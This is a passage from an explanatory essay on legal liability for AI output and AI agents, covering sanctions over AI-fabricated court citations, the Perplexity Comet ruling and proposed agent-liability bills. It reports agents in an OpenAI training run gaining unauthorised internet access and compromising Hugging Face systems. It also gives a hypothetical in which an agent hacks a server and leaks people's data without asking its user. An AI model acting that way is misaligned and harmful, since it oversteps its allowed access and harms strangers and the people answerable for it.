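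On 5 February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a trial. On 9 October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations. She held that even if his explanation was true, he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read. She did not object to his using AI.

The duty applied regardless of how much he had contributed to the brief, but the punishment depended on his state of mind. Failla was acting on her own initiative, so she could impose sanctions only if she found bad faith. She concluded that he knew his citations were unsound or had deliberately avoided finding out. This finding concerned his knowledge rather than whether he felt in control.

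Lawyers cannot escape the duty by having nothing to do with the document. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that another judge in the same New York court sanctioned a lawyer who, among other things, had let people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised.

### Is strict responsibility fair?

The main argument for such a rule is that it gives people a reason to check. A lawyer who knows that "the AI wrote it" will not excuse her has more reason to look up every case, and she can do this before the document has any effect. The court also doesn't have to work out how much of the text was hers.

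A rule that makes one person responsible can also keep colleagues from relying on one another to check a document. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case from December 2025 in which a law firm partner used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. The lead lawyer did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. The court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000. If everyone who handles a document can blame someone else, perhaps nobody will read it carefully, but this is less likely when the rule singles out one person.

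Evidence that the threat of punishment works is harder to find. The lawyer in the New York case continued to file false citations after the judge had warned him, and another court had already sanctioned the Illinois partner for the same kind of mistake. But courts mainly see the lawyers whom the rule failed to deter, not those who found a fake case and deleted it before filing. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare how often false citations appear in similar filings where such penalties do and do not apply.

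The main objection is that strict responsibility also falls on people who could not check. The client in the New York case lost because of citations that it had hired a lawyer to get right. A Delaware case suggests a compromise in which everyone has the same duty, but the punishment takes account of who had a real chance to fulfil it. Keckley (2026), in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, reports that a judge found three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One of them, the local counsel, said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

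Strict responsibility is therefore easiest to defend when a person has the time and knowledge to check an AI's work before it takes effect, and the power to reject it. Lawyers usually meet these conditions, but a recruiter with 20 seconds per applicant does not. Her employer could give her more time and punishing her would not, so holding the employer responsible is fairer and more likely to prevent mistakes.

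There can still be good reasons to make someone pay for harm that was not her fault, because otherwise the victim bears the cost. Harvard researchers have compared AI systems to dogs, drawing on medieval English law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they would hold owners answerable for both low-risk systems ("Pomeranians") and high-risk ones ("pit bulls"), with closer regulation of the high-risk ones. Making an owner pay for a bite does not imply that she wanted the dog to bite or could have stopped it at that moment.

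### Liability for an agent's actions

The law has long been able to assign intent without knowing what anyone felt. In a paper described in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford point out that courts infer intent from conduct and even attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They argue that courts can likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or organisations behind it.

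The next question is which of them should answer for what the AI did. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered part of this question on 4 August 2026 in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and sued the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law.

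The court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates directly with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the site, with the agent's help. It called the agent "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), and lifted an order that would have barred the agent from Amazon.

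The ruling attributes the whole action to the user, although she only partly steered it. She says what she wants to buy, and Perplexity's servers determine where to click. By Douer and Meyer's original measure, her share of the responsibility for those clicks could be close to zero.

The ruling may be bad for users. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the judges worried that a ruling against Perplexity could expose users to criminal liability. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) infers from the result that a user might break the hacking law even though her agent cannot. The law covers only intentional access without permission, so someone shopping through her own account may face little risk. The court limited its decision to the evidence in this case, which has gone back to the lower court.

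US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would spread liability more widely. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make anyone who knowingly runs an agent liable if the agent recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Hawley defends the bill with the argument that supporters make for Rule 11, predicting that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" if they were liable.

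The bill followed an incident in which no customer had delegated anything. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, relays an account that agents in an OpenAI training run gained unauthorised internet access between May and July 2026 and targeted the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm adds that there was still no federal statute on liability for AI agents in November, and that one large provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

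Older law partly settles who is responsible for ordinary purchases. Dickinson Wright says that under a statute in force in nearly every US state, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind a person even if nobody reviewed it. If this law applied to the Lisbon booking, the woman would probably have to pay the hotel. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a person can also ratify, or confirm, a choice they did not authorise by knowingly accepting its benefits. The woman might do this by staying at the riverside hotel and eating the breakfast.

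It is less clear who should pay when an instruction was vague. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, raises this as an open question about S. 5051, a Senate bill that would promote standards for recording what users have authorised their agents to do. In its example, someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than she expected. A record would prove what she typed but not what she meant by "good".

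Responsibility is even harder to assign when an agent harms strangers. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a May 2026 discussion paper by a working group in Singapore. A woman tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its record shows that it would normally have asked her first, but it reasoned that she was asleep and the class might fill up. Under a recklessness standard like the one in the Hawley–Murphy bill, she would probably not be liable, because she had no reason to expect hacking. If the law treated her like a dog owner, she might have to pay, even though her only way to prevent the harm was to restrict the agent's access before she went to bed.
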